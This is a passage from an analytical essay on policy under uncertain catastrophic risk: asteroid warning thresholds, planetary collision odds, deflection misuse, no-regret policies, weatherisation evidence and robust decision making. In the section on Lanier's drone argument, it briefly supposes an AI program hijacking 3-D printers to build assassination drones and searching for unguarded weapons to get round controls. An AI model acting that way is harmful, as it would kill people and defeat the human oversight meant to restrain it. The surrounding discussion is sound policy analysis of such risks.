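The agencies chose 1% as the threshold for warnings as a compromise between alarming people needlessly and telling them too late. Preparations on the ground can wait until the probability of impact reaches 10%, because by then astronomers can predict much more accurately where the asteroid would land. Space missions take far longer to prepare, so planning for them starts at a lower probability.

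The agreed criteria narrowed the argument about how to respond to 2024 YR4 but still left room for judgement. The asteroid clearly qualified for a warning, and SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) confirms that no earlier asteroid had. It never came near the threshold for preparations on the ground. Whether it qualified for mission planning was less clear, because it might have been smaller or larger than the 50-metre threshold. When astronomers know only an object's brightness, the criteria treat an absolute magnitude of 26 as equivalent to 50 metres. 2024 YR4 had a magnitude of about 24, which is brighter, so on a literal reading the planning should have begun. But SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) records that the agencies thought it too early for immediate action and chose to keep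 watching.

The probability of impact peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. By the 21st it was below 1%, and on the 24th IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave it as 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000. Astronomers had spent the intervening weeks taking more measurements, and no government had begun building anything. In March the James Webb Space Telescope measured the asteroid at about 60 metres. That would have settled the question about mission planning, but by then the question no longer mattered.

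A similar alarm had ended even sooner. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) reports that in late 2004 the impact probability of Apophis, a much larger asteroid about 375 metres across, reached almost 3%. Within days astronomers found Apophis in older images and ruled out the impact. If their probabilities are sound, about 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach 3% will miss, so neither episode means that the astronomers had exaggerated.

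ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) reports that the asteroid still had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon in spring 2025, when it became too faint for telescopes on the ground to see again until 2028. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the numbers behind that figure. The best estimate was that the asteroid would cross a plane through the Earth in 2032 at −269,000 km along one axis, with a standard error of 23,000 km. To hit the Moon, it had to cross between −260,500 and −257,870 km. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation has about 4% of its probability in that range.

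De Wit and colleagues found the asteroid again with Webb in February 2026, when it was reflecting about as much light as an almond at the distance of the Moon (NASA, 2026). The new estimate of its crossing point is −280,610 km, with a standard error of 720 km, so the nearest crossing point that would mean a lunar impact is nearly 28 standard errors away. The asteroid will miss the Moon's centre by about 22,900 km, and de Wit and colleagues also exclude any impact on the Earth for the next hundred years.

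Rules made in advance are limited to the dangers their makers thought of. The agreed thresholds cover only impacts on the Earth, so they gave no guidance about an impact on the Moon. *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) estimated that debris from a lunar impact could hit satellites with between 10 and 1,000 times the normal number of particles, causing years' worth of wear in a few days. It suggested extending planetary defence to the space around the Earth and the Moon.

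Even so, the case shows that people can agree on a policy before they know the risk. In 2017 nobody had heard of 2024 YR4, but the agencies could already agree what they would do at a 1% or 10% chance of impact without agreeing how worried to be about asteroids. The minister and the astronomer can agree on a break-even probability in much the same way. But the agencies' agreement was useful only because they also had a trusted way to tell whether an asteroid was above the threshold. Without such a method, people who agree to act above 1% will argue instead about whether the probability is above 1%.

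### Collisions between planets

Planets can collide too, although in this case the sensible policy is to do nothing. The solar system is chaotic, so tiny differences in the planets' current positions grow into large differences later. Astronomers therefore can't calculate a single future over billions of years. Instead, they run many simulations from slightly different starting positions, all compatible with present measurements, and count how often each outcome occurs.

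In 2009 the astronomers Jacques Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau published 2,501 simulations covering five billion years. In about 99% of them, the planets kept orbiting much as they do now. *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) counts 16 collisions, or 0.64%. Mercury hit Venus or the Sun in 15 of these, and Mars hit the Sun in the other. None involved the Earth. But in one simulation the orbits of all the inner planets became unstable after about 3.4 billion years, and Laskar and Gastineau ran 201 more versions of it with small changes. *Is the Solar System Stable?* (2012) reports that the Earth collided with Mars in 29 of these, with Venus in 18 and with Mercury in one. If one run in 2,501 reaches this state, and 48 in 201 then end in a collision with the Earth, the overall chance is about 1 in 10,000. This estimate is very rough because it depends on a single unstable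 run.

*Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit* (2015) questions even this. None of its 1,600 simulations destabilised the Earth's orbit, and it raises the possibility that Laskar and Gastineau's program followed Mercury's closest passes too coarsely. That may be so, but if the odds were 1 in 10,000, 1,600 runs would probably include no destabilised orbits anyway.

Passing stars make the outlook somewhat worse. *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future* (2025) includes them in several thousand simulations, again over five billion years, and finds about a 0.2% chance that the Earth will collide with another planet or leave the solar system. The stars increase Mercury's chance of instability by 50 to 80%. These results depend heavily on the strongest encounter, whose likely strength is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. In *On the long-term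 stability of the Solar System* (2022), which looks at weak encounters, 30 of 2,880 simulations became unstable and one ended with the Earth hitting Mars. *Future trajectories of the Solar System* (2023) finds that even if a star passed the Sun at less than 100 times the Earth's distance from it, the Earth would have only a 0.48% chance of hitting another planet.

The risk claim is sound, and its probability isn't absurdly small. But 0.2% spread evenly over five billion years, or 50 million centuries, is 1 in 25 billion per century. Perfect protection for the next century would therefore be worth $4,000 if the loss L is the $100 trillion used so far, or $24,000 if it is Posner's $600 trillion. Nobody knows how to move a planet, however, so the share r of the loss averted is zero for every policy available now, and no probability could justify the cost.

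People can thus accept the risk claim and reject every policy against the risk, as claim (a) says. They can ignore the dispute over the figures, because 1 in 10,000 and 0.2% lead to the same decision. But they do need to know roughly when the collision might happen. If the 0.2% applied to the coming century, perfect protection would be worth $200 billion, and research into moving planets would probably be justified.

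### The deflection dilemma

Anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth may also be able to push one towards it. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro raised this problem, the *deflection dilemma*, in 1994. In the passage that Marks quotes, they warn that people could misuse such a method on a much shorter time scale than that of large asteroid impacts. Misuse is a *countervailing risk*, a new danger that comes from the policy meant to reduce the first one.

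The break-even rule can include it. Let q be the probability that, over the century, somebody misuses the deflection system and causes a loss as large as L. With no side benefit, the system is worth building if

p·r·L > C + q·L

which gives

p > (C/L + q) / r

In the running example, the system costs $50 billion, L is $100 trillion and r is 0.8. Without misuse, p* was 0.0625%. If q is 0.1%, p* rises to (0.05% + 0.1%) / 0.8, or about 0.19%. The astronomer, who puts the chance of an impact at 1%, should still build the system, and the minister still should not. Somebody who puts the chance at 0.1% should build it only if they ignore misuse.

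The dilemma is much sharper with real asteroids. The present odds of an impact by one more than a kilometre across are 1 in 120,000, and at those odds even a free system would do more harm than good if q were above 1 in 150,000. Astronomers can estimate p with telescopes, but estimating q means guessing how governments, armies and terrorists will behave over a hundred years, and nobody can guess that to within one part in 150,000.

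One reply is that misuse would probably do less damage than the impacts the system is meant to prevent. Small asteroids are far more common than large ones, so an attacker would more easily find one that could destroy a city than one that could wreck civilisation. A government that wants to destroy a city could also use missiles instead of waiting for an asteroid to pass. If the loss from misuse would be a hundredth of L, then q counts for a hundredth as much, and p* in the example falls back to about 0.064%.

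Governments may also be able to put off building the system. Sagan advised waiting until world politics had matured. Surveying first makes waiting easier, because a government can hold back until astronomers have found an asteroid on course for the Earth. At that point p is close to 1, and q would have to be nearly 80% to outweigh the benefit. I find this the most convincing reply for asteroids that astronomers can find decades ahead, but it doesn't help against an object they find only a few months before impact.

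The political scientist Daniel Deudney proposes a different safeguard, in which a consortium of spacefaring states would jointly control the system. That should lower q, since no government could aim an asteroid alone, but the states would first have to agree to share control.

Deflection is also dangerous when it is used honestly. The former astronaut Rusty Schweickart points out that it puts people at risk who were safe before, because the predicted point of impact moves across the Earth's surface before it leaves the planet. If the mission fails halfway, the asteroid hits somewhere else. Marks imagines an American mission that moves the impact point to Moscow along the way, and a Russian government that threatens to retaliate. This danger arises only when there is an asteroid to deflect, so it reduces r in the formula and does not change q.

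### How far the comparison carries

Asteroids are an unusually good case for anyone who wants governments to prepare for unlikely events. The computer scientist Nick Szabo, in a 2012 blog post called *Pascal's Scams*, gives three reasons to distrust long-shot claims about enormous gains or losses, and they work well as tests:

1. Can anyone tell a very small probability from an extremely small one, such as 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a billion?
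2. Does anyone know the range and size of the possible consequences, including those of the remedy?
3. Could some observation greatly lower the probability or refute the claim?

The asteroid warning passes the first test because astronomers can distinguish a 1 in 5,000 chance from a 1 in 120,000 chance, and it passes the third because a few nights of telescope observations can end an alarm. It also does well on the second, since astronomers could say how far the blast from 2024 YR4 might reach, though scholars still disagree about whether the largest impacts would cause extinction. The deflection system does less well on the second test because its consequences include misuse. A warning can therefore pass all three tests while the policy against the threat remains doubtful. Similarly, the warning about colliding planets rests on good physics but justifies no spending.

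Asteroid impact probabilities are well supported partly because asteroids follow fixed physical laws, regardless of what anyone forecasts. Astronomers can also check their methods against thousands of other asteroids. A probability for a war or for the misuse of a new technology may also be given as a percentage, but it lacks this kind of support because people react to forecasts and new technologies have no long record to extrapolate from.

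The contrast between physical and social risks is real, but it is a matter of degree. Estimates for passing stars rely only on physics, yet they depend on an encounter whose strength is uncertain by orders of magnitude. Pandemics are a social risk, since they depend on how people travel, farm and respond to illness, but past outbreaks give a rough idea of how often to expect them. The comparison depends on whether people have a method they would trust for estimating the probability, even when they dislike the answer. Someone who cites asteroid defence to support a policy against another danger needs to show that such a method exists for that danger too, or that the policy is worth having without one.

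### Preparing for the very largest impacts

Even within planetary defence, people disagree about what a low probability implies. Marks thinks governments focus too much on asteroids that could destroy a city, because these are the most likely to hit, and neglect objects about ten kilometres across, which could end civilisation or the human species. He thinks the size of that loss outweighs its low probability.

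The strongest part of the case concerns long-period comets, which come from far outside the planets' orbits. Surveys can list nearby asteroids decades ahead, but not these comets, which become visible only on their way in. Marks cites Yeomans's estimate that astronomers might first see one near Jupiter's orbit as little as nine months before it hit the Earth, and the astronomer Michael A'Hearn's estimate that launching a mission against it would take two to four years. A defence built after the comet was found would therefore come too late. Nuclear explosives are the only mature technology able to stop an object that large, so Marks wants them ready to launch or already in space. Marks accepts the deflection dilemma this creates, arguing that any technology powerful enough would be open to misuse, so waiting for a safer one gains nothing. But a government that waits does avoid the danger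 of misuse in the meantime.

Marks also criticizes the way people talk about the odds. An event that happens on average once in a hundred million years could happen next year. A survey changes what we know about the objects in space without changing their paths. Astronomers would have called an impact extremely improbable the day before they discovered a comet heading for the Earth.

The probability still matters, even though all of this is true. Nobody knows when the next such impact will come, but astronomers have an idea of how often they come. At 1 in 1.5 million per century, the chance for next year is about 1 in 150 million. The day before the discovery, the government would have had only that small probability to act on. A survey that lowers the probability gives the government a good reason to spend less, even though it doesn't change any asteroid's path. The surveys give no such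 reason for comets, so that part of the argument holds up better.

Marks suggests that even a trillion dollars would be a reasonable price for eliminating the danger. At a risk of 1 in 1.5 million, a system that worked perfectly for a century would be worth that much only if L were at least $1.5 million trillion, 2,500 times Posner's figure for human extinction. Marks reaches such values by including the countless people who might live in the future, and relies on Matheny's calculation to claim that protection would be cheap relative to what it saves. If the future population is large enough, the objection that the system could be misused also becomes weaker, because a nuclear war that left survivors would be a much smaller loss than extinction. Someone who counts mainly the people alive today could accept all of Marks's facts about comets and still refuse to pay a trillion dollars.

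## Policies that are worth having even if the risk is not real

A comet defence is useless without a comet, so nobody can judge it without some view of the risk. The food reserve is different because it also helps in ordinary bad harvests, and that benefit alone covers its costs. A policy whose side benefits alone cover its costs is called a *no-regret policy*. The separation claim is most defensible for policies of this kind, since a government that adopted only these could apparently do so without settling whether the risk of catastrophe is real.

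### Doing without the forecasts

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* favors such policies because Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can justify an estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Forecasters have only their own judgement to rely on. No past event resembles losing control of a superintelligent machine, so they can't count past cases as a car insurer does. Nor can they calculate from a theory, as astronomers partly do with asteroids, because nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments develop.

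These judgements vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and people with a strong record in forecasting spent months trying to persuade each other about such risks, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the forecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures indistinguishable from zero on the published graph.

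Governments can't choose between the estimates by checking who has been right before. To argue this, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1% and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Such events almost never happen, so the exaggeration barely affects the second forecaster's score. Under one common scoring rule, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before we could be 95% confident that the better one would come out ahead, and under another, about a trillion. Scoring rules can also penalize forecasters much more for going too low than for going too high. Under the first rule, anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens can never recover. A forecaster who is unsure therefore has a reason to report the higher end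 of the range.

This is a strong argument against trusting a forecast of extinction just because the forecaster is good at predicting elections. But it shows only that a track record would not reveal whether the high estimates are exaggerated. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who fear AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. They set aside reasons the forecasts might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom should bear the burden of proof. That may be a good rule for a democracy, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

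Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help "even if the risk is negligible". In a comment below the essay, a reader asks whether the policies should also help if the risk is high.

A policy can be worth having in ordinary times and still make the catastrophe worse, in which case r, the share of the loss averted, is negative. Suppose the minister replaces the country's scattered food stores with one big depot beside a port. This saves $2 billion but would make the loss from an asteroid impact 1% greater. If that loss, L, is $100 trillion, the extra loss is $1 trillion, so the depot does more harm than good if the chance of an impact is above 0.2%. The depot passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test, but the astronomer, who puts the chance at 1%, should oppose it.

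The expected gain from a policy is B − C + p·r·L, where p is the probability of the catastrophe. If the other quantities stay fixed, the gain is linear in p, so a policy that is worth having both when p is zero and at the highest probability anyone takes seriously is also worth having at every probability in between. Narayanan and Kapoor check whether a policy is worth having when p is zero, but the reader also wants them to check the highest probability.

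The same reader objects that Narayanan and Kapoor can't know that restrictions on AI would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate the risk. They could answer that we can know an action raises a risk without knowing how large the risk is. For example, keeping petrol beside a stove makes a fire more likely. But we know this because we know how fires start, so Narayanan and Kapoor need an account of how AI might cause a catastrophe, which they left for later work such as *AI as Normal Technology*.

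### Controlling the weapon instead of the attacker

In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) sets the risk claim aside in a different way. He imagines a small assassination drone that anyone can make cheaply on a 3-D printer. In one scenario, teenagers or terrorists make so many that nobody can find and stop them all. In the other, a program takes over the printers and does the same thing. Lanier thinks the difference hardly matters, because the harm comes from what he calls the *actuator*, the device that turns a decision into a physical effect. A random process that released the drones would be just as bad. He therefore thinks governments should control the drones. Preventing AI would do nothing about them, and he regards the fear of AI as a distraction.

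Some controls are worth having even if the risk from AI is not real. If the drones need a particular explosive, a government that keeps it off the market stops both people and AI programs from arming them. People who think dangerous AI is a myth and people who are terrified of it can both support that control.

They still need a view about some risk, though. Lanier concedes that the drones may never become a problem, in which case the control would be a waste of money. They don't have to settle how likely an attack by a program is, provided that attacks by people are likely enough to justify the control. Lanier has replaced a disputed risk with a more familiar one, which is useful, but the decision still depends on probability.

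The argument fails when the best control depends on who the attacker is. Suppose a government can afford only one of two measures. Licensing 3-D printers would stop 80% of attacks by people, who have to show identification and are afraid of prison, but only 10% of attacks by a capable program, which could hijack licensed printers. Controlling the explosive would stop half of both kinds of attack. Licensing is better if all the attackers are people, but controlling the explosive is better if a program is behind more than three in seven attacks. These percentages are invented, but any control that works by deterring people or checking their identity will raise the same problem.

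A capable program could also look for another weapon when a government blocks the first, and Lanier himself expects many dangerous actuators to appear. Controlling the cheapest and easiest to use may be enough to stop teenagers, but a program could search for any left unguarded. The government would then have to guard them all or find some way to control the program.

Lanier said in 2014 that no algorithm was yet good enough to run the drones, so nobody had to worry about a program running them. That part of his argument is out of date, because AI systems now carry out long and complicated tasks on computers by themselves. But his case for controlling the drones never depended on that claim.

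### No-regret policy in the climate debate

Politicians had been making similar arguments about climate change since the 1980s. In January 1989 the American secretary of state, James Baker, told the newly formed Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that the world probably could not safely wait until scientists had resolved every uncertainty. The Los Angeles Times' *40-Nation Environmental Panel* reports that he also wanted the first steps to be justifiable on their own merits. Energy efficiency was the obvious first step, since it would reduce America's dependence on foreign oil as well as its emissions.

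President George H.W. Bush made the same argument to the panel in 1990. In the text kept by his presidential library, he praised American measures "that make sense on their own merits" while research continued. The following year, the National Academies advised that the United States could cut some emissions at very low cost, and perhaps save money, through measures such as building codes and more efficient cars.

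The IPCC's *No Regrets Options* later defined these policies as ones whose benefits exceed their costs. By convention, the benefits include other environmental improvements but exclude any climate damage avoided, so economists can add them up without judging how bad climate change will be. These side benefits can still be hard to measure. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) says that they may sometimes be comparable to the cost of cutting emissions, but that estimates vary widely.

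### A test of the promised side benefits

Insulating homes looks like an ideal no-regret policy. The US government's Weatherization Assistance Program has provided insulation, new furnaces and draught-proofing free to more than seven million low-income households since 1976. It pays only for measures that engineers expect to save at least a dollar of energy for every dollar spent.

Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, tested those expectations on about 30,000 households in Michigan. They could not bar eligible households from the programme, so they encouraged about a quarter of them, chosen at random, to apply. Their staff made almost 7,000 home visits and more than 32,000 phone calls, and helped people with the paperwork. The encouragement raised participation from under 1% to about 6% and cost more than $1,000 for each home weatherised.

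The encouragement was random, so any later difference in energy use between the groups should come from the extra 5% of households that joined. If average use in the encouraged group falls by 1%, those households must have cut theirs by about 20%. Fowlie and colleagues found roughly that. The table gives the averages for households that joined because of the encouragement. The lifetime values assume that the improvements last 16 years on average, with future savings discounted at 3% a year.

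| | Projected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved per year (million British thermal units) | 56 | 17 |
| Value of energy saved over the lifetime | $9,810 | $2,920 |
| Cost of the work | | $4,585 |

Engineers had promised more than two dollars of savings for every dollar spent, but households got 64 cents. To check whether savings were low because people were keeping their homes warmer, Fowlie and colleagues sent surveyors to measure indoor temperatures. They found at most a small increase, worth less than $2 a year to a household. They think errors in the engineers' model are a more likely explanation, partly because the model overestimated by more than 25% how much gas the homes were using before the work.

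If households had paid for the work themselves, their return would have been −2.3% a year. For society as a whole it was −7.8%, even counting the benefits of cleaner air and lower carbon emissions. Society's return was lower because household bills help pay for pipes and power lines, which cost the same however much energy people use. When one household's bill falls, others have to cover the difference.

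Assuming the same lifetime and discount rate, the programme cut carbon dioxide emissions at a cost of $201 a ton, while the government's official estimate of the harm from a ton was $38. If the projected savings had been right, the cost would also have been $38 a ton, so the programme would have broken even only with the climate benefit included. Unless it had other benefits, it wasn't a no-regret policy for society even on the projected savings.

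The Department of Energy's *Getting It Right* (2015), a response to an early draft of the study, points out that the homes were in southern Michigan, used mostly gas and had unusually low energy bills. The government was also spending far more than usual on the programme at the time, to stimulate the economy. These are good reasons not to apply the result to the whole country. The department also objects that the costs include safety work, about 15% of the total in its own evaluation, and that rising energy prices would make the savings about 10% more valuable. With both corrections, the Michigan homes still save only about $3,200 of energy for $3,900 of work.

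The department estimated the programme's energy savings at 1.4 times their cost in normal years, and slightly below their cost during the stimulus. Including health and safety raises the estimated benefits to about four times the cost. Fowlie and colleagues found that the department had derived nearly $5,000 of these benefits per home from reduced mortality, by asking residents whether anyone had needed medical attention because the home was too cold or too hot. It then made a series of assumptions to turn the answers into deaths prevented. The department also left out the harm from the increases in radon and formaldehyde that its researchers had measured in weatherised homes. There may be real health benefits, but this is weak evidence for such a large estimate.

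Other studies suggest that Michigan's results were bad but not an anomaly. *Decomposing the Wedge Between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs* (Christensen, Francisco and colleagues, 2021) examines more than 9,800 homes in Illinois and finds that they achieved about 51% of the projected savings. Errors in the engineers' model could explain up to 41% of the shortfall and uneven workmanship up to 43%. The work still paid for itself in about 42% of the homes, so the programme would do better if it could identify those homes in advance. Georgia Tech (2026) describes a review of 17 evaluations from the past five decades. The evaluations consistently show that such programmes make energy more affordable for poor households, but many of the earlier ones had poorly chosen control groups.

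An error of this size could end the agreement over the food reserve. Suppose the reserve cost $10 billion, delivered only half of its promised $12 billion in benefits in ordinary years, and would avert 1% of the loss after an impact. It would then break even at an impact probability of 0.4%, or 1 in 250. The astronomer would still want the reserve but the minister would not, and they would again be arguing about how likely an impact is.

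No-regret policies therefore rely on a forecast of ordinary benefits instead of a forecast of catastrophe. The forecast of benefits can also be badly wrong, but people can check it. Researchers found the mistake in Michigan by reading gas and electricity meters for a few years, and nobody can check an estimate of human extinction in a similar way.

### Why the policies don't exist already

When nobody has adopted a policy that seems to pay for itself anyway, many economists suspect that it has costs its supporters have missed. Kotchen, Rising and Wagner (2023) show how much this matters for climate policy. The IPCC estimates the cost of cutting emissions separately for each technology, and finds that the world could cut its 2030 emissions by 16% while saving money. That figure is zero in three leading economic models, which assume that people would already have made any cuts that save money.

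The IPCC finds that emissions could be cut by 43% at costs of up to $50 a ton, while the economic models average 26%. If we ignore the 16% that supposedly saves money, the two approaches differ by less than two percentage points at costs between $20 and $50 a ton. Almost all of the disagreement is therefore about whether no-regret policies exist.

The IPCC says such policies can exist because markets and governments work imperfectly. People may lack information or be unable to borrow, prices may be misleading, and regulations may be bad. A policy that fixes one of these failures can do better than the market, but only if the fix costs less than it gains.

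Pandemic prevention is a plausible example. Shulman and Thornley's calculations suggest that it would pay for itself even without counting the risk of an unprecedented plague. But no company could charge everyone who benefited, and voters rarely reward a government for preventing a pandemic.

The case for weatherisation is less clear. Low returns could explain why few people buy insulation with their own money, but not why so few accept it for free. The long application process probably put many off. A government could simplify the forms, but having builders in the house also takes time and trouble, which engineers' estimates usually leave out. Kotchen and colleagues think the truth probably lies between estimates for particular technologies, which are often too optimistic, and economists' models, which are often too pessimistic.

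So if a supposedly no-regret policy hasn't been adopted, that is a reason to look for hidden drawbacks, but not proof that there are any. People judging such a policy may also credit it with benefits that would have come anyway. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay notes that AI companies already try to make their systems controllable, because customers want products that follow instructions. The side benefit of a rule requiring this is only the improvement beyond what the companies would have made without it.

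### How much of a policy the side benefits can justify

No-regret policies may also be too weak for the danger. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chairman, told the meeting on the day of Baker's speech that greater energy efficiency was critically important but would not be enough, because fossil fuels supplied 80% to 85% of the world's energy. Later figures support him. The IPCC thinks the world could halve its emissions by 2030 at costs below $100 a ton. Even on the panel's optimistic estimate, less than a third of that reduction would pay for itself.

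The strongest measures against a catastrophe often have little other use, as with the deflection system. If the chance of extinction from AI were 10%, and policies with good side benefits removed a twentieth of it, the remaining risk would be 9.5%. Those policies would still be worth adopting, but if the risk is real, there is reason to do more. A government that adopts only no-regret policies because it cannot estimate the risk will spend the same amount as one that is certain there is no risk.

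Even when a policy passes the test, how much of it to adopt still matters. Suppose the minister and the astronomer must decide how many months of food to store. Each month's supply costs $10 billion and would avert another 1% of the $100 trillion loss from an impact. The first month's supply also helps in ordinary bad harvests, but later months' supplies help only in rarer, worse ones, so their side benefits are smaller.

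| Month of food | Cost | Side benefit | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 12 | below zero |
| Second | 10 | 9 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
| Third | 10 | 3 | 0.7% (1 in 143) |

The minister, who puts the chance of an impact at 1 in 10,000, should buy one month's supply. The astronomer, at 1 in 100, should buy all three. They can agree to buy a reserve without settling how likely an impact is, but they can't agree on its size.

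The astronomer could hide this disagreement by proposing a two-month reserve as a single package. It would cost $20 billion and bring $21 billion of side benefits, so it would be "on balance helpful" even if no asteroid ever came. But the second month costs $1 billion more than its side benefits are worth, so if no asteroid came, the minister would do better with a one-month reserve. To find out how much of a policy is worth having without the risk, we have to compare costs and side benefits for each addition, because a net gain from the first part can offset a net loss from the second.

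Climate policy has the same structure on a much larger scale. On the IPCC's estimates, someone who thinks emissions do no harm should still support cutting them by 16%, because those cuts save money. Someone who values avoiding a ton of carbon dioxide at $20 should support a 32% cut, and someone who values it at $50 should support a 43% cut. That value depends on how much damage one expects from climate change, so people who disagree about the risk will also disagree about how far to cut beyond 16%.

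## Comparing policies across many probability estimates

Side benefits can justify a first month's supply of food, but the government can't use them to choose between a food reserve, a telescope survey and a deflection system. Some analysts try to make such choices without first agreeing on any probabilities. They developed their methods for *deep uncertainty*, where the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the models, the probabilities or the values at stake. If the methods work, they give officials a procedure for applying the separation claim.

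### Testing first and agreeing afterwards

*Agreeing on Robust Decisions* (Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014), a World Bank working paper, contrasts two ways of reaching a decision. In "agree on assumptions", experts settle what the future will probably be like, then analysts look for the policy that does best in it. In "agree on decisions", analysts test every policy under many assumptions, then the parties look for one they can all accept. Analysts can use the same measure of success in both, such as benefits minus costs.

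A plan to protect New Orleans from the strongest hurricanes shows how the first approach can go wrong. The defences would cost about $20 billion. Suppose such a hurricane has a 1 in 500 chance of striking each year and would do $25 billion of damage. The benefits are then worth $6 billion at a discount rate of 3%, or $1.3 billion at 7%, so the defences would cost more than they are worth. But suppose climate change and sinking land make the flood five times as likely over the century, and a fuller count puts the damage at $60 billion. At 3%, the benefits are then worth $46 billion, more than twice the cost.

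Both sets of assumptions are defensible. People who want the defences will argue for the second set and their opponents for the first, so they may argue about hurricanes when their disagreement is about the defences. A policy chosen as the best under one set of assumptions may also be "brittle", meaning it does very badly if those assumptions are wrong. Kalra and colleagues recommend looking for a *robust policy*, one that does acceptably well across a wide range of assumptions, even if it isn't the best under any of them. For example, a farmer might plant a crop that survives both drought and heavy rain instead of one that yields more in a normal year.

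### Three plans for a forest

In a small example from the same paper, a local government manages a forested river catchment. It wants to limit floods downstream and supply water to farmers, and it has three plans, which might include dams, canals and forest management. Four experts expect four different futures:

- (A) The climate and the demand for timber stay as they were.
- (B) There is more rain and more demand for timber.
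- (C) There is less rain and more demand for timber.
- (D) There is less rain, and international climate programmes create a demand for new forest.

Analysts score each plan in each future from −4 to +4. Plan 1 has the highest score in A but scores −2 in B, where heavy rain could cause erosion and flooding. In the two dry futures, it provides more flood protection than necessary. Plan 2 has the best score in B, at 3. Plans 2 and 3 both do reasonably well in nearly every future.

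A plan's *regret* in a given future is how much worse it does than the best plan for that future. Plan 1's regret in B is 3 − (−2) = 5, while Plans 2 and 3 never have a regret above 1. The experts can therefore drop Plan 1 without settling who is right about the rain. Even the expert who expects past rainfall patterns to continue loses at most one point by agreeing to drop it.

Choosing between the other two is harder. Plan 3 has a slightly lower average regret, 0.5, but the average counts the four futures equally, so it always ranks plans in the same order as expected value would if each future had a probability of one in four. Kalra and colleagues think equal probabilities are defensible when nobody has better estimates. But Plan 2 is the best plan in heavy rain, so someone who is fairly sure of heavy rain should prefer it. Although the experts could reject a plan without using probabilities,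 they may need them to choose between the remaining two.

### Robust decision making in California

*Robust decision making* (RDM), which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed around 2000, uses computers to do the same thing with far more futures. It has four steps:

1. Analysts and the people affected list their goals, the possible policies and the things they are uncertain about.
2. A computer model simulates each policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of the uncertain factors.
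3. The analysts search the results for the conditions in which each policy fails. If someone suggests an improvement, they go back to the first step.
4. The parties weigh the remaining policies against each other, and repeat the process until they agree on one.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in Southern California, used RDM to check its long-term plan. Across 21 climate models, projected warming in the region ranged from 0.1 to 2.1°C, and the projected change in winter rain and snow ranged from a 19% fall to an 8% rise. The agency wanted to keep its total cost low, including the cost of importing water to cover shortages.

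Analysts tested the plan in 200 futures, which differed in climate, economic growth, costs and how well the agency carried out the plan. The cost was unacceptably high in 120 of them. The plan was especially likely to fail if the climate became drier, imported water became harder to get and less rain soaked into the groundwater basin.

The agency then suggested eight additions, such as using water more efficiently and storing the surplus from wet years. Every version with additions cost less and failed less often than the original. MEDIATION's policy brief *Robust Decision Making* reports that adaptive versions also failed less often than fixed ones. In an adaptive version, the agency would compare supply with demand every five years and invest more if it expected a shortage. The agency decided to make its plan flexible and expand water recycling and storage straight away, which reduced the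 number of high-cost futures from 120 to 25. According to Kalra and colleagues, the process helped win over even customers who had doubts about climate change.

This is a success for the method. People with different views of the climate could support the same plan, probably in part because stored and recycled water is useful whenever imports run short, for whatever reason. But the 200 futures cover a range of possibilities, and nobody claims they are equally likely, so failing in 25 of them does not mean the improved plan has a 12.5% chance of failure. If those 25 are mostly very dry and the climate is becoming very dry, the plan may well fail.

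Sometimes planners can buy enough safety so cheaply that they hardly need to consider probabilities. In 2008 Copenhagen's water managers designed drains for 70% more run-off than the city then had. Nobody had calculated that figure precisely, but making drains bigger costs little at the design stage and a lot later. The deflection system offers no such cheap protection, because most of the cost comes from having a system at all.

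### Four rules for choosing without probabilities

Suppose the treasury can afford only one of the astronomer's three proposals. A panel accepts four estimates of the chance of an impact this century as plausible and rejects the astronomer's own estimate of 1 in 100 as too extreme. The table shows each policy's average gain compared with doing nothing, in billions of dollars, based on the costs and benefits from the running example. The reserve is assumed to be useless after an impact.

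| Chance of an impact | Food reserve | Telescope survey | Deflection system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 | −0.75 | −49.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 4.2 | −42 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 49.2 | 30 |
| 1 in 500 | 2 | 99.2 | 110 |

The least controversial rule is *dominance*, which rejects a policy if another is at least as good under every estimate and better under at least one. It rules out doing nothing, because the reserve always gains $2 billion. It doesn't rule out any of the three policies, since each is the best under at least one estimate.

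The *maximin* rule is to choose the policy with the best worst case. For all three policies, the worst case is a 1 in 500 chance of an impact, which brings an expected loss of $200 billion if the government does nothing. The reserve reduces that loss to $198 billion, the survey to $100.8 billion and the deflection system to $90 billion, so the deflection system is the maximin choice.

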